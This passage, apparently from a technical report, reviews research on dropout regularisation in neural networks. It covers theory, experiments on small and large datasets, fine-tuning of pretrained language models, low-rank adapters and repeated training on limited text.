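The teacher's output has a variance of a third, so the last row describes very noisy data. At a learning rate of 0.1, dropout helps early in training only if the noise variance exceeds about 2.5. When Mori and Mignacco optimized the learning rate and p together, the best p was 1, which means no dropout. This suggests that early in training, dropout only makes up for a learning rate that is too high.

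Later in training, the hidden units can specialise, each matching a different unit of the teacher, but too much dropout prevents this. Little or no dropout therefore worked best when there was little noise. With a lot of noise, an unspecialised network at p = 0.7 did better than a specialised one at p = 0.96.

The theory assumes a fresh example at every step, so the network never trains on the same noise twice. It therefore does not cover memorisation of repeated examples, the main danger with a small dataset. Mori and Mignacco leave training on repeated examples to future work.

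### What the penalty leaves out

Except for Mori and Mignacco's equations, every formula in this section averages over all masks, but real training draws one mask per example and takes a noisy step. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) points out that, after a decade of work on dropout, there was still no theoretical convergence analysis of these noisy steps.

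Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, used an experiment to separate the penalty, which they call dropout's explicit effect, from the influence of the noise, which they call its implicit effect. To reduce the noise, they drew k masks for each example and averaged the gradients. This divides the gradient variance due to the masks by k but leaves the average loss, and so the penalty, unchanged. The results still changed, which suggests that the penalty is not the whole explanation.

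When Wei and colleagues trained a recurrent language model on Penn Treebank, a text collection of nearly 900,000 tokens, validation performance declined as k, the number of dropout masks averaged per example, rose. To confirm that the loss of gradient noise was responsible, they put the noise back by adding a suitable multiple of the difference between the gradients for two random masks. This difference averages to zero, so it restores the noise without changing the penalty. With four masks per example and the added noise, the model again did as well as with ordinary dropout.

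They then replaced dropout altogether, substituting a penalty on each hidden unit's squared output, weighted by how strongly the predictions respond to it, for the explicit effect and artificial gradient noise for the implicit effect. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss per token, for which lower is better. The best perplexity without a regulariser was about 120.

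| Method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.0 |
| Explicit penalty only | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Explicit penalty and artificial noise | 73.0 |

The penalty alone achieved roughly three quarters of dropout's improvement, and the noise accounted for the rest. The formula gives the most weight to words whose predicted probability is not close to 0 or 1, as the factor q_i(1 − q_i) does in logistic regression. When Wei and colleagues weighted all words equally, perplexity rose to 108.8, barely better than with weight decay.

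Gradient noise may matter most when data are scarce. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 23.4 with one mask per example and 23.1 with four. On a fifth of that text, four masks were worse than one, at 47.4 against 46.1. However, even the smallest of these collections is large by the standards of most small-data problems.

The penalty also shrinks as the network gets wider. If n hidden units contribute equally to an output of 1, the squared-error penalty is (1 − p)/(pn). At p = 0.5 that is 0.1 for ten units and 0.001 for 1,000. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chizat, Marion and Yesbay, 2025) proved that the penalty persists in very wide networks only if both p and the learning rate shrink in proportion to 1/n, which would make training impractically slow. With ordinary settings, dropout in such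 networks becomes equivalent to computing the gradient with the whole network and then updating a random subset of units, with steps 1/p times as large.

They tried this alternative on two classes of MNIST digits, using a network with 4,000 hidden units, and it performed almost as well as standard dropout. This result is hard to explain by either co-adaptation or averaging, accounts that Chizat and colleagues call "hypothetical", because in this procedure no unit has to work without the others and no thinned network makes a prediction. But the task is easy, and the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer.

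In deep networks, dropout masks can also cut every path from input to output. With ten units per layer and p = 0.5, all the units in a given layer are dropped about once in 1,000 passes, so in a network with 50 layers, about 5% of passes carry no signal. *Dropout Neural Network Training Viewed from a Percolation Perspective* (2025) proves that this loss of paths can make training break down in deep networks without biases. The paper does not claim that this explains slow training in practice.

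### Where the penalty and averaging accounts agree and differ

For linear regression, the two accounts describe the same equation. The average loss of the thinned networks equals the loss of their average prediction plus the variance of their predictions, and that variance is the penalty. The same holds for logistic regression. In the previous section's example, the scaled network's log probability was 0.14 higher than the thinned networks' average, and that difference is the dropout penalty for the scaled weights.

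Some work describes dropout both as an average of networks and as a penalty. *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017) treats dropout as an average of networks, but in its small simulation dropout left almost the same error as weight decay. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (Kimura and Hino, 2022) describes dropout as an average of the best fits within many smaller models, and derives a penalty that depends on how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to each weight.

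Of the two accounts, only the penalty account predicts that dropout boosting fails. The penalty is the gap between the thinned networks' average loss and the ensemble's loss, and dropout boosting trains just the ensemble's prediction, without training the network to reduce that gap. The penalty account also explains why normally distributed multipliers can match ordinary dropout, because in linear regression the penalty depends only on the multipliers' variance.

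The averaging and penalty accounts also make different predictions about width. A wider layer has more thinned networks to average, which suggests that dropout should work at least as well as in a narrower one. But if the units contribute equally to the output, the penalty at a fixed p shrinks as the layer widens. In Arora and colleagues' experiment with two digits, the generalisation gap grew with width at every drop rate. This is consistent with a weakening penalty, though wider networks might have overfitted more anyway. If the penalty account is right, doubling the width of a hidden layer would require lowering p from 0.8 to about 0.67 to keep the penalty the same.

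## How dropout's benefit changes with the size of the training set

Srivastava and colleagues found on MNIST that dropout made no difference on the smallest training sets, where one would expect it to help most. Later experiments with small sets of photographs showed clear gains. The experiments differ in the placement and strength of dropout and in the difficulty of the task, which may matter as much as the number of examples.

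### A sweet spot on MNIST

The MNIST experiment used one network, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024 and 2,048 units, and ten outputs. Srivastava and colleagues trained it with and without dropout on random samples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 digits. The network had about 4 million weights, or about 40,000 per example for the smallest sample and 80 for the largest. The retention probability was always 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs.

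Dropout gave no improvement with 100 or 500 training digits. With more data it lowered test error, by an amount that first grew with the training set and then shrank. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the network has enough weights to overfit a few hundred digits despite dropout's noise. With 50,000 digits, there is much less overfitting to prevent. They conclude that each combination of architecture and drop rate has a "sweet spot", a training set too large for the network to memorise despite the noise but small enough that overfitting is still a problem.

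With about 200,000 news articles for training, dropout reduced the error rate only from 31.05% to 29.62%. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this small gain to the size of the dataset. It is less certain that dropout doesn't help with very small training sets, because they used the same drop rates for every sample size in the digit experiment. Those rates did not help the network learn from 100 digits, but another rate might have.

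### Artificial data with known noise

*Regularization Effect of Dropout* (Zhao, 2021), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, repeated the MNIST experiment. Srivastava and colleagues had not reported some settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, so Zhao chose them. Dropout again helped only in a middle range of sample sizes, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on one particular choice of settings.

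Zhao then used artificial tasks, where the useful features are known exactly. Each task has two classes, and the examples in each class come from a normal distribution with a variance of 4 in every feature. The average of each informative feature differs by 2 between the classes. The best possible accuracy follows from these numbers.

| Task | Features | Informative features | Best possible accuracy |
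|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | 2 | 2 | 76% |
| Ten-feature | 10 | 10 | 94% |
| Noise | 10 | 1 | 69% |

The networks had two hidden layers, usually of 100 units each, and a drop rate of 0.5 for the inputs and both hidden layers. Zhao trained them on 10 to 10,000 examples and averaged over 100 networks for each point on the curves.

On the ten-feature task, dropout improved accuracy only for training sets of intermediate size. The pattern was weaker on the two-feature task, where dropout had stopped helping by 500 examples. With ten examples on that task, dropout reduced both the generalisation gap and test accuracy.

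In the noise task, dropout made networks rely less on the nine useless features when the training set was large, but more when it was small. Zhao measured this reliance by removing the one informative feature and checking how well the trained network still predicted its training labels. Since the nine features contain no information about the class, any accuracy well above 50% comes from chance patterns in the training set. Zhao concludes that dropout can sometimes make overfitting worse.

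Dropping inputs probably contributed to this result. Half the time, the mask removed the only informative feature, and the network could then reduce its training loss only by using noise. A linear example shows why this matters more in small samples. Suppose the correct answer equals the first of two inputs, and the second is noise on the same scale. Least squares gives the noise input a weight of zero. If the two inputs happen to have a correlation of r in the training set, input dropout at p = 0.5 gives the noise input a weight of

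r / (2 − r²)

times that of the informative one, because the noise input serves as a partial substitute when the other is missing. Chance correlations are typically about 1/√n with n examples. The noise input's relative weight is therefore about 17% with ten examples but only 1.6% with 1,000.

Zhao's measure of reliance on noise also tends to give dropout a high score, because it removes an input and only the dropout networks were trained to predict their training labels with inputs missing. The result is a good reason not to drop inputs at a high rate when a few features may hold most of the signal, but it provides little evidence about dropout applied only to hidden units.

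Zhao also varied the width of the network on the noise task. Dropout began to help at about 100 examples with 10 units in each hidden layer, and at no fewer than 1,000 examples with 1,000 units. The wider network has about 4,600 times as many weights, so the number of examples needed grew far more slowly than the number of weights. The wide network overfitted heavily on datasets that were still too small for dropout to help. Without dropout, its generalisation gap at 1,000 examples was about 30 percentage points, compared with less than 10 for the narrow network.

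### Are small datasets too easy to fit?

Zhao explains the lack of benefit on small datasets differently from Srivastava and colleagues. A network can fit ten points with a simple boundary between the classes. Many hidden units then do the same job, so removing some changes little. With more points, the network has to bend the boundary around individual noisy examples, which requires its units to work together. Dropout can then help by disrupting this co-adaptation. With abundant data, the network can no longer fit every noisy point, and the boundary becomes simple again.

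Several of Zhao's measurements support this account. In networks trained without dropout, the size of the weights, the sharpness of the loss around the final weights and the sensitivity of the output to the inputs all rose and then fell as the training set grew. In the wider network, both the peak and the range in which dropout helped came at larger sample sizes. Zhao also removed random units from networks trained without dropout, and the networks trained on small datasets lost the least accuracy. In plots of the two-feature task with 100 examples, the boundary learned without dropout formed small islands around misplaced points, and dropout removed most of them. With ten examples, the boundary was simple with or without dropout.

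This evidence is suggestive, but Zhao acknowledges that it does not prove that dropout needs a complex network to work. A network with test accuracy close to 50% also can't lose much accuracy when units are removed, so part of the apparent robustness on small datasets may only mean that the network had learned little. (Zhao also plotted training accuracy, which is less open to this objection.) Weight decay, like dropout, helped only in a middle range of sample sizes, although it never removes a unit, so an explanation that depends on units standing in for one another is incomplete.

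A simpler reason may be that very small training sets contain too little information. On the noise task, consider a classifier that computes the average of each class and draws a straight boundary halfway between them. It has no islands to remove and no hidden units to co-adapt. By a rough calculation, it would classify only about 58% of new examples correctly after training on ten examples, compared with 66% after training on 100 and a best possible 69%. With ten examples, the boundary is simple but points in the wrong direction. Smoothing a network's boundary can't correct its direction, so a regulariser that favours smooth boundaries helps little until there are more data.

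The two original explanations also differ on whether a higher drop rate should help. It should if a large network memorises a small dataset in spite of the masks, but it should make little difference if the network's fit is already simple. Zhao used only one drop rate in these comparisons, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Gains with a few images per class

Brigato and Iocchi (2020), in *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, varied the drop rate and found that dropout often helped on small datasets. They took between 10 and 1,280 images per class from three datasets with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image, in three sizes of about 27,000, 102,000 and 398,000 weights.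 They applied dropout only to the last layer, at a rate of 0, 0.4 or 0.7.

The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the middle-sized network gained from a drop rate of 0.7, compared with no dropout. Each result is an average over ten runs without data augmentation.

| Images per class | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
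| 40 | 2.5 | 10.7 | 0.9 |
| 80 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 160 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 320 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 640 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,280 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

On SVHN, as on MNIST, dropout helped most at an intermediate training set size. All three networks gained most with 40 images per class, or 400 in total, when dropout added 9 to 11 points. On MNIST, however, dropout did not help at all with 500 images. The gains on CIFAR-10 have no clear peak, and the middle-sized network gained slightly more with 12,800 images than with any smaller number. The smallest network gained between 2.5 and 4.1 points, a little less than the 5 points that Brigato and Iocchi mention in their discussion. On Fashion-MNIST, no network gained more than 1.6 points from a drop rate of 0.7, and networks occasionally lost a fraction of a point.

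With ten images per class, raising the dropout rate from 0.4 to 0.7 improved accuracy in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, but usually by about a percentage point or less. This is only weak evidence that a higher rate would make dropout helpful on the smallest datasets.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example with an even smaller training set of 12 images. Average validation accuracy over eight runs was 62.8% without dropout and 70.2% with a drop rate of 0.5. The standard deviations were 7 and 8 points, so the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 points if the runs are independent. The gain is about twice that, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

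### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different tasks. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, with small grey images of centred objects, and Brigato and Iocchi also found almost no gain from dropout on it with 100 training images. The large gains were on SVHN, whose digits vary in lighting and background. A network trained on a few hundred such photographs has many more irrelevant details to fit, so dropout may have more overfitting to prevent.

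The studies also applied dropout in different places. In the MNIST network, a path from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output stays intact 10% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In Zhao's networks, it stays intact 12.5% of the time. Brigato and Iocchi dropped units at only one point, so a path stays intact 30% of the time even at a drop rate of 0.7. Their convolutional layers always received the complete image, and the last layer then classified it using between 256 and 1,024 learned features, much like the logistic regression in the previous section. Their dropout may therefore have disrupted the network less, despite the higher rate.

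Training length can also affect such comparisons, because dropout slows learning. A fixed number of epochs may be enough for the ordinary network but too few for the dropout network. In *Personalized Wrist–Forearm Static Gesture Recognition Using the Vicara Kai Controller*, which used small datasets of one person's gestures, the validation curve reached its minimum at about epoch 15 without dropout and epoch 30 with it. A comparison at epoch 15 would have underestimated the dropout network's performance.

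Brigato and Iocchi avoided this problem by recording each network's highest test accuracy during training. This gives every network the best possible stopping point, so the gains they found from dropout do not come only from making up for stopping too late. It also makes every score somewhat optimistic. If the MNIST network first learned something useful and then memorised its 100 digits despite the masks, recording its best epoch might have shown a benefit that was no longer visible at the end of training.

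Network size alone is a less convincing explanation. The MNIST network had about 40 times as many weights as Brigato and Iocchi's middle-sized one, and Zhao's results show that width matters. But Brigato and Iocchi's largest network had 15 times as many weights as their smallest and gained about as much from dropout on SVHN. No experiment here varies the task, dropout placement, drop rate and stopping rule one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. A first step that needs little compute would be to train the original MNIST network on 100 and 500 digits with dropout only in its last layer, at several drop rates.

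A larger comparison shows that dropout can greatly reduce performance when its settings do not suit the network. *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) tested dropout on five tabular and five image datasets, with 15 runs for each. Performance was measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Dropout significantly improved the score on only two datasets, both tables with about 20,000 rows. It reduced the score from 0.740 to 0.477 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.224 to 0.099 on a set of 3,745 pictures of balls.

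In the convolutional layers, this version of dropout removed whole channels, each of which holds one learned feature's values across the entire image. This disturbs the network much more than removing single values. Opperman and colleagues also chose the learning rate and the size of each network without dropout, then searched for the best drop rates with those settings fixed. A successful search should find drop rates that perform at least close to the baseline, because rates near zero give almost the same network as no dropout. The large declines in performance on images therefore point to a problem with the search or the setup, and are poor evidence that dropout in general harms image networks.

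### Wider layers tolerate higher drop rates

The best drop rate depends on the width of the network as well as on the data. *Generalized Dropout* (2016) reports that dropping half the units (p = 0.5) leaves too few in narrow layers, and proposes a method that learns the retention probability during training and adjusts it to the width. *IndyLSTMs* (2019) also found that the best rate depends on width, in recurrent networks for recognising handwriting. In six-layer networks trained on one of its datasets, the best drop rate was zero with 32 units per layer, 0.1 with 64, and as high as 0.4 in wider networks. The number of layers made much less difference.

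Mori and Mignacco's exact theory leads to a similar conclusion, and their formula for early training can be used to calculate the effect. The table uses a one-unit teacher, a noise variance of 0.25 and a learning rate of 1.

| Hidden units | Best retention probability | Average number of units kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 0.22 | 3.4 |

In a wider network, the best dropout setting keeps more units but a smaller share of them. The theory assumes a new example at every step and the same learning rate for every network width, so these numbers are not recommended settings. They agree with the penalty account in the previous section, in which a wider layer needs a lower p to keep the penalty equally strong.

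On MNIST, Srivastava and colleagues found that a network with three hidden layers of 2,048 units had nearly the same test error for any p, the probability of retaining a unit, between 0.4 and 0.8. At p = 0.1, test error rose to 2.7%, and training error was also high, so the network was underfitting. When they enlarged the layers as p fell, to keep the average number of retained units constant, the error at p = 0.1 was 1.7%. Some of the harm from a high drop rate therefore comes from retaining too few units.

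A user with little data may choose a narrow network to limit overfitting, but narrow networks tolerate only lower drop rates. Copying a rate of 0.5 from a network with thousands of units is therefore likely to cause underfitting. If the user keeps a very wide network instead, Zhao's results suggest that dropout may need more examples before it helps.

### Medical and tabular data

Recent studies of medical data rarely vary both the number of examples and the drop rate. In *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026) trained 39 small convolutional networks on mammograms, chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of skin lesions. They used seven fractions of each training set, from 5% to 100%, and repeated every combination five times, for 5,460 runs in total. They kept the training settings the same throughout, so the experiment shows how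 performance depends on sample size but not how dropout changes that relationship.

Sgarro and colleagues found that the ranking of the 39 networks on a reduced training set did not reliably predict their ranking on the full one, so they advise against using small subsets to select an architecture. The same caution probably applies to drop rates, since the best rate can change with the number of examples.

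Other medical studies vary the dropout rate but not the sample size. *Alzheimer's disease detection from structural brain MRI using FFA U-Net segmentation* compares rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and reports accuracies of 98.42%, 98.90% and 98.21%. The paper attributes the lower scores to overfitting at 0.3 and underfitting at 0.7. But the differences are less than one percentage point, and the comparison does not include a rate of zero, so it can't show whether the network needed dropout.

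*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of predicting the time until an event, such as a patient's death, on 49 tabular datasets with between 26 and 100,000 records. Neural networks did better as the number of records grew, but their predictions got worse when features outnumbered records. Dening and colleagues take this as a hint that the networks were overfitting and might benefit from regularisation, even though every network already used early stopping. The main comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, so this result is a reason to test dropout on datasets with more features than records, but not evidence that it would work.

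### When data are plentiful

At the other extreme, dropout can do harm by preventing a network from fitting its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* using ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained vision transformers of three sizes, varied the amount of data for the smallest, and tried drop rates at intervals of 0.05. The best rate fell as the dataset grew or the network shrank, and in some cases it was zero. Every run lasted 4,000 steps, so networks with less data also trained on each image more times, and the trend with dataset size combines both effects.

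Even a drop rate of 0.1 seriously harmed small networks trained on the full dataset. The table gives validation accuracy for three network designs, averaged over three runs.

| Network | No dropout | Dropout throughout | Early dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.9% | 67.9% | 74.3% |
| Mixer-S | 71.0% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
| Swin-F | 74.3% | 71.6% | 74.7% |

Early dropout, in the last column, means using dropout at the start of training and then switching it off. It improved accuracy and lowered the final training loss, so these networks fitted their training data better than networks trained without dropout. In longer, 600-epoch runs with ViT-T, it worked whether the early phase lasted 5 epochs or 300.

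To find out why, Liu and colleagues compared the gradients from different batches. For about the first 1,000 steps, dropout made these gradients smaller but more consistent in direction, and closer to the gradient for the whole training set. The network therefore took smaller steps but moved further from its starting weights. After that, dropout made the gradients less accurate, which fits the finding that switching dropout off helps. The benefit also nearly disappeared with very large batches, whose gradients are already close to that of the whole training set.

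For networks that overfit, Liu and colleagues recommend the opposite schedule, late dropout, which begins after an initial period of training. They tested this with stochastic depth, a relative of dropout that skips whole blocks of layers at random. ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, reached 77.0% accuracy without stochastic depth, 81.6% with it throughout training, and 82.3% when stochastic depth began after 50 epochs. On a second large network, the late start raised accuracy from 78.0% to 78.6%.

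The late schedule looks more relevant to small datasets, where fitting the training examples is rarely difficult. But Liu and colleagues classify a network as overfitting if standard dropout improves it, so a user has to run that comparison before choosing a schedule. The gain from starting late was also much smaller than the gain from using stochastic depth at all, and far too small to detect with 50 or 100 validation examples.

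## Fine-tuning and repeated training on limited text

Most of the experiments so far used networks trained from random starting weights. People with a few hundred texts usually fine-tune a pretrained language model instead. The model has already learned language, so training on their examples only has to adjust what it does. That changes how long to train, which score to watch and how much regularisation helps.

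### Starting near a solution

In the linear calculation earlier in this report, stopping early left the weights partway between their starting point of zero and the full fit. When training starts from pretrained weights, stopping early leaves the weights partway between their pretrained values and the full fit, which keeps the network close to a solution that has already proved useful on other data.

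The estimation problem from the beginning of the report shows how much the starting point can matter. With four readings of a true value of 1, ridge regression with λ = 4 pulled the estimate towards zero and cut the expected squared error from 1 to 0.5. If other data have already suggested a value of 0.8, pulling the estimate towards 0.8 with the same penalty gives an error of 0.26, and raising the penalty to 100 reduces it to 0.04. Pulling the estimate towards zero with a penalty of 100 gives an error of 0.93. Strong regularisation is therefore safe only when the starting point is good.

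### Poor runs that are not overfitting

Fine-tuning can still go wrong by chance. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) measured this by fine-tuning BERT, an early pretrained language model, in 2,100 runs across four tasks from the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. Within each task, the runs differed only in the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples. These two factors affected the results about equally, and some starting weights did well on several tasks.

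The paper also gives an early stopping algorithm, meant to improve the expected result from a fixed computing budget rather than to prevent overfitting. When results depend this much on chance, starting several runs and abandoning the weakest also makes sense, though a small validation set may not be enough to identify them.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) examined why some fine-tuning runs fail and identified two separate problems. In some runs, the gradients nearly vanished early in training, an optimisation failure. Other runs reached almost the same training performance but differed widely in validation accuracy. Neither the small size of the datasets nor the loss of pretrained knowledge was a sufficient explanation for the failures. Only the second problem resembles overfitting. Early stopping and dropout cannot fix a run whose training loss never fell, so that loss is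 the first thing to check after a poor result.

### How many epochs to fine-tune

Recent work suggests that reasoning models can be fine-tuned on a small set of examples for far more epochs than most people would expect. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They fixed the number of weight updates at 51,200, with one example per update, so fewer examples meant more epochs. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

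| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

All three models did much better with 8 epochs than with one. After that, Olmo3-7B levelled off, while the smallest model lost more than half of its accuracy between 8 and 128 epochs. Repetition may not be the only cause of the decline, because the number of different examples also fell from 6,400 to 400.

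Extra examples can still help when the number of epochs stays the same. In a separate mathematics test, Olmo3-7B trained for 16 epochs on solutions written by a stronger model. Its accuracy was 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600, though the larger set also took four times as many updates.

Repetition helped partly because the model learned to finish its answers. Olmo3-7B reached the end of its answer in 24% of attempts after one epoch and about 89% after 32, and an unfinished answer can't be correct. Training on examples with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on examples with correct ones. With 400 examples and 16 epochs, the wrong ones gave higher accuracy on two of the three tests. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that these examples came from harder problems. Both findings fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to set out a long solution,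 using mathematics it had learned in pretraining. For a task that requires new facts, or a single label for each text, 32 epochs may be too many.

### Whether validation loss is the right signal

Early stopping on validation loss would have ended these runs too soon. Kopiczko and colleagues held out 1,000 examples, and the loss on them kept rising while accuracy on the reasoning problems improved.

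*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. Ni and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs and tested it on multiple-choice questions. The model picks the option with the lowest loss, so only the differences between options matter. Suppose the correct option has a loss of 2.0 and a wrong one 2.3, and that later in training these rise to 2.6 and 3.4. The model now predicts both texts less well, but the gap in favor of the correct one has grown from 0.3 to 0.8. In the experiment, the average gap kept growing after validation loss had begun to rise. Ni and colleagues suspect that overconfidence on parts of the text drives up the loss, as it does in the classifiers discussed earlier.

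Accuracy does fall if training continues for long enough. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, repeated 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without added regularisation, validation loss began to rise at about step 10,000 (epoch 28), and scores on other tasks began to fall at about step 30,000 (epoch 84). Early stopping on validation loss with a patience of a few epochs would have ended training soon after epoch 28 and missed what the model learned from then until epoch 84.

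Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model's top prediction is right for nearly every token in the training set's example solutions, which requires no validation data. Olmo3-7B reached 98% on this measure at 16 epochs, when its accuracy also levelled off. For Qwen3-4B the signal came slightly late. The measure was 96% when the model achieved its best result, and 99.9% after accuracy had dropped by more than three points.

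Their experiment supports using the measure to choose the number of epochs, but it does not test stopping partway through a run. They trained a new model for every entry in the table and lowered the learning rate gradually over the planned length of each run. At epoch 16 of a 128-epoch run, the learning rate would still have been much higher than at the end of a 16-epoch run, so a checkpoint taken then might be worse than the model from the shorter run.

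For generated text, scoring several checkpoints' answers to validation questions is more direct than measuring loss, but it takes more computation and the scores can be very noisy. If a checkpoint answers 30 questions once each with 39% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. Validation loss is still useful for comparing whole training methods. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, models with lower validation loss also made fewer errors on three sets of test questions.

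### Dropout in low-rank adapters

Many people fine-tune only a small addition to each layer, known as a low-rank adapter. *LoRA Dropout as a Sparsity Regularizer for Overfitting Control* (2024) gives the standard form,

h = W₀x + BAx

where x is the layer's input, h its output and W₀ its pretrained weights, which stay fixed. Training changes only the two thin matrices A and B. Their product starts at zero, so the network begins exactly as pretraining left it. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W₀ has 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8, meaning that A has eight rows and B eight columns, has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

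*Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), a review, notes that adapters can still overfit small or specialised datasets. Dropout on the adapter's inputs leaves the pretrained part, W₀x, unchanged. By the linear-regression formula for dropout, the penalty then applies only to the correction BA, so it pulls the layer towards its pretrained behaviour. Dropout throughout the network would also disrupt features that already work.

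Whether adapter dropout helps seems to depend on the length of training. *ALLoRA* (2024) argues that the noise from the masks doesn't average out over a short run. In its experiments, high drop rates gave the worst results after short fine-tuning and the best after long fine-tuning, when adapters without dropout overfitted. In one of these tests, a digit classifier was pretrained on only 4,096 images and fine-tuned on another 512.

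*Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) tested adapter dropout on a network for brainwave recordings with 5.8 million weights. A dropout rate of 0.5 matched or improved accuracy, and the gain was usually larger when the adapter had a higher rank and so more weights that could overfit. The paper used such a high rate because the network was small. It cites earlier advice to use 0.1 for language models with 7 or 13 billion weights and 0.05 for those with 33 or 65 billion.

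Results on brainwaves and digits are weak evidence about fine-tuning language models, since text is very different. They do suggest comparing dropout rates at the number of epochs the final run will use, because a comparison after one epoch would favour no dropout.

### When a model sees each text once

Large language models have often been trained on each text only once. Before a model trains on a text, its weights don't depend on that text, so its loss and gradient there are unbiased estimates of the loss and gradient on new text from the same source. On a second pass, the weights already depend on the text, and the model can lower its training loss by memorising it. With one pass and few duplicates, dropout has little overfitting to prevent, but its noise still slows learning.

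In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested dropout in single-epoch pretraining with three models. They trained BERT on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with a dropout rate of 0 or 0.1. They also trained two versions of Pythia, which predicts the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, on a different text collection. For Pythia, they compared no dropout with a rate of 0.3, used either throughout training or only for the first 35%.

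The models trained without dropout had lower loss on new text. Pythia trained without dropout was also better at recognising grammatical sentences across 67 types of construction. After fine-tuning, BERT trained without dropout was better at finding answers in a passage and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a further test, averaged over three runs, the larger Pythia model learned more slowly with a drop rate of 0.15 than with none, and the harm was greater at 0.3.

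Early dropout did not help either, although it had improved small image networks that trained for many epochs. The overall result fits Mori and Mignacco's theory of training on fresh examples, in which dropout did not help early in training once the learning rate was well tuned. Liu, Bauer and Manning still used dropout when fine-tuning BERT for two or three epochs, but did not test whether it helped in fine-tuning.

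### Repeating a limited corpus

The supply of good text is growing more slowly than the computing power available for training, so developers have more reason to repeat the text they have. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a model that fills in missing words, for the same number of steps on either 34 billion tokens once or 134 million tokens 256 times. The table shows how often each version filled in the right token on new text.

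| Training text | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, one epoch | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered the score by 0.9 points when text was plentiful and raised it by 1.2 points when the model trained on the same text repeatedly, recovering less than half of the 2.8 points lost to repetition. A larger version of T5 trained without dropout for the first 16 epochs learned faster at the start and reached about the same final accuracy as one trained with dropout throughout. A version with 2.8 billion weights needed a dropout rate of 0.2 or 0.3, because at 0.1 its accuracy still fell late in training.

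Xue and colleagues also tried adding weight decay to dropout, but training broke down. Later work had much more success with weight decay. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimated the lowest loss that each of several methods could reach with 200 million tokens of web text.

| Method | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best network size and number of epochs | 3.75 | 42.5 |
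| Strong weight decay, ever larger network | 3.43 | 30.9 |
| Ensemble of ever more networks with 300 million weights | 3.27 | 26.3 |
| Ensemble of ever more and ever larger networks | 3.17 | 23.8 |

The 3.75 comes from trained models, whereas the other losses are extrapolated from a trend to its limit. It already includes the benefit of stopping after the best number of epochs, so early stopping alone left much room for improvement. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without extrapolation. A network with 257 million weights, trained on 100 million tokens, reached a loss of 3.88 with standard weight decay and the best number of epochs. Tuning weight decay and the learning rate as well reduced the loss to 3.42.

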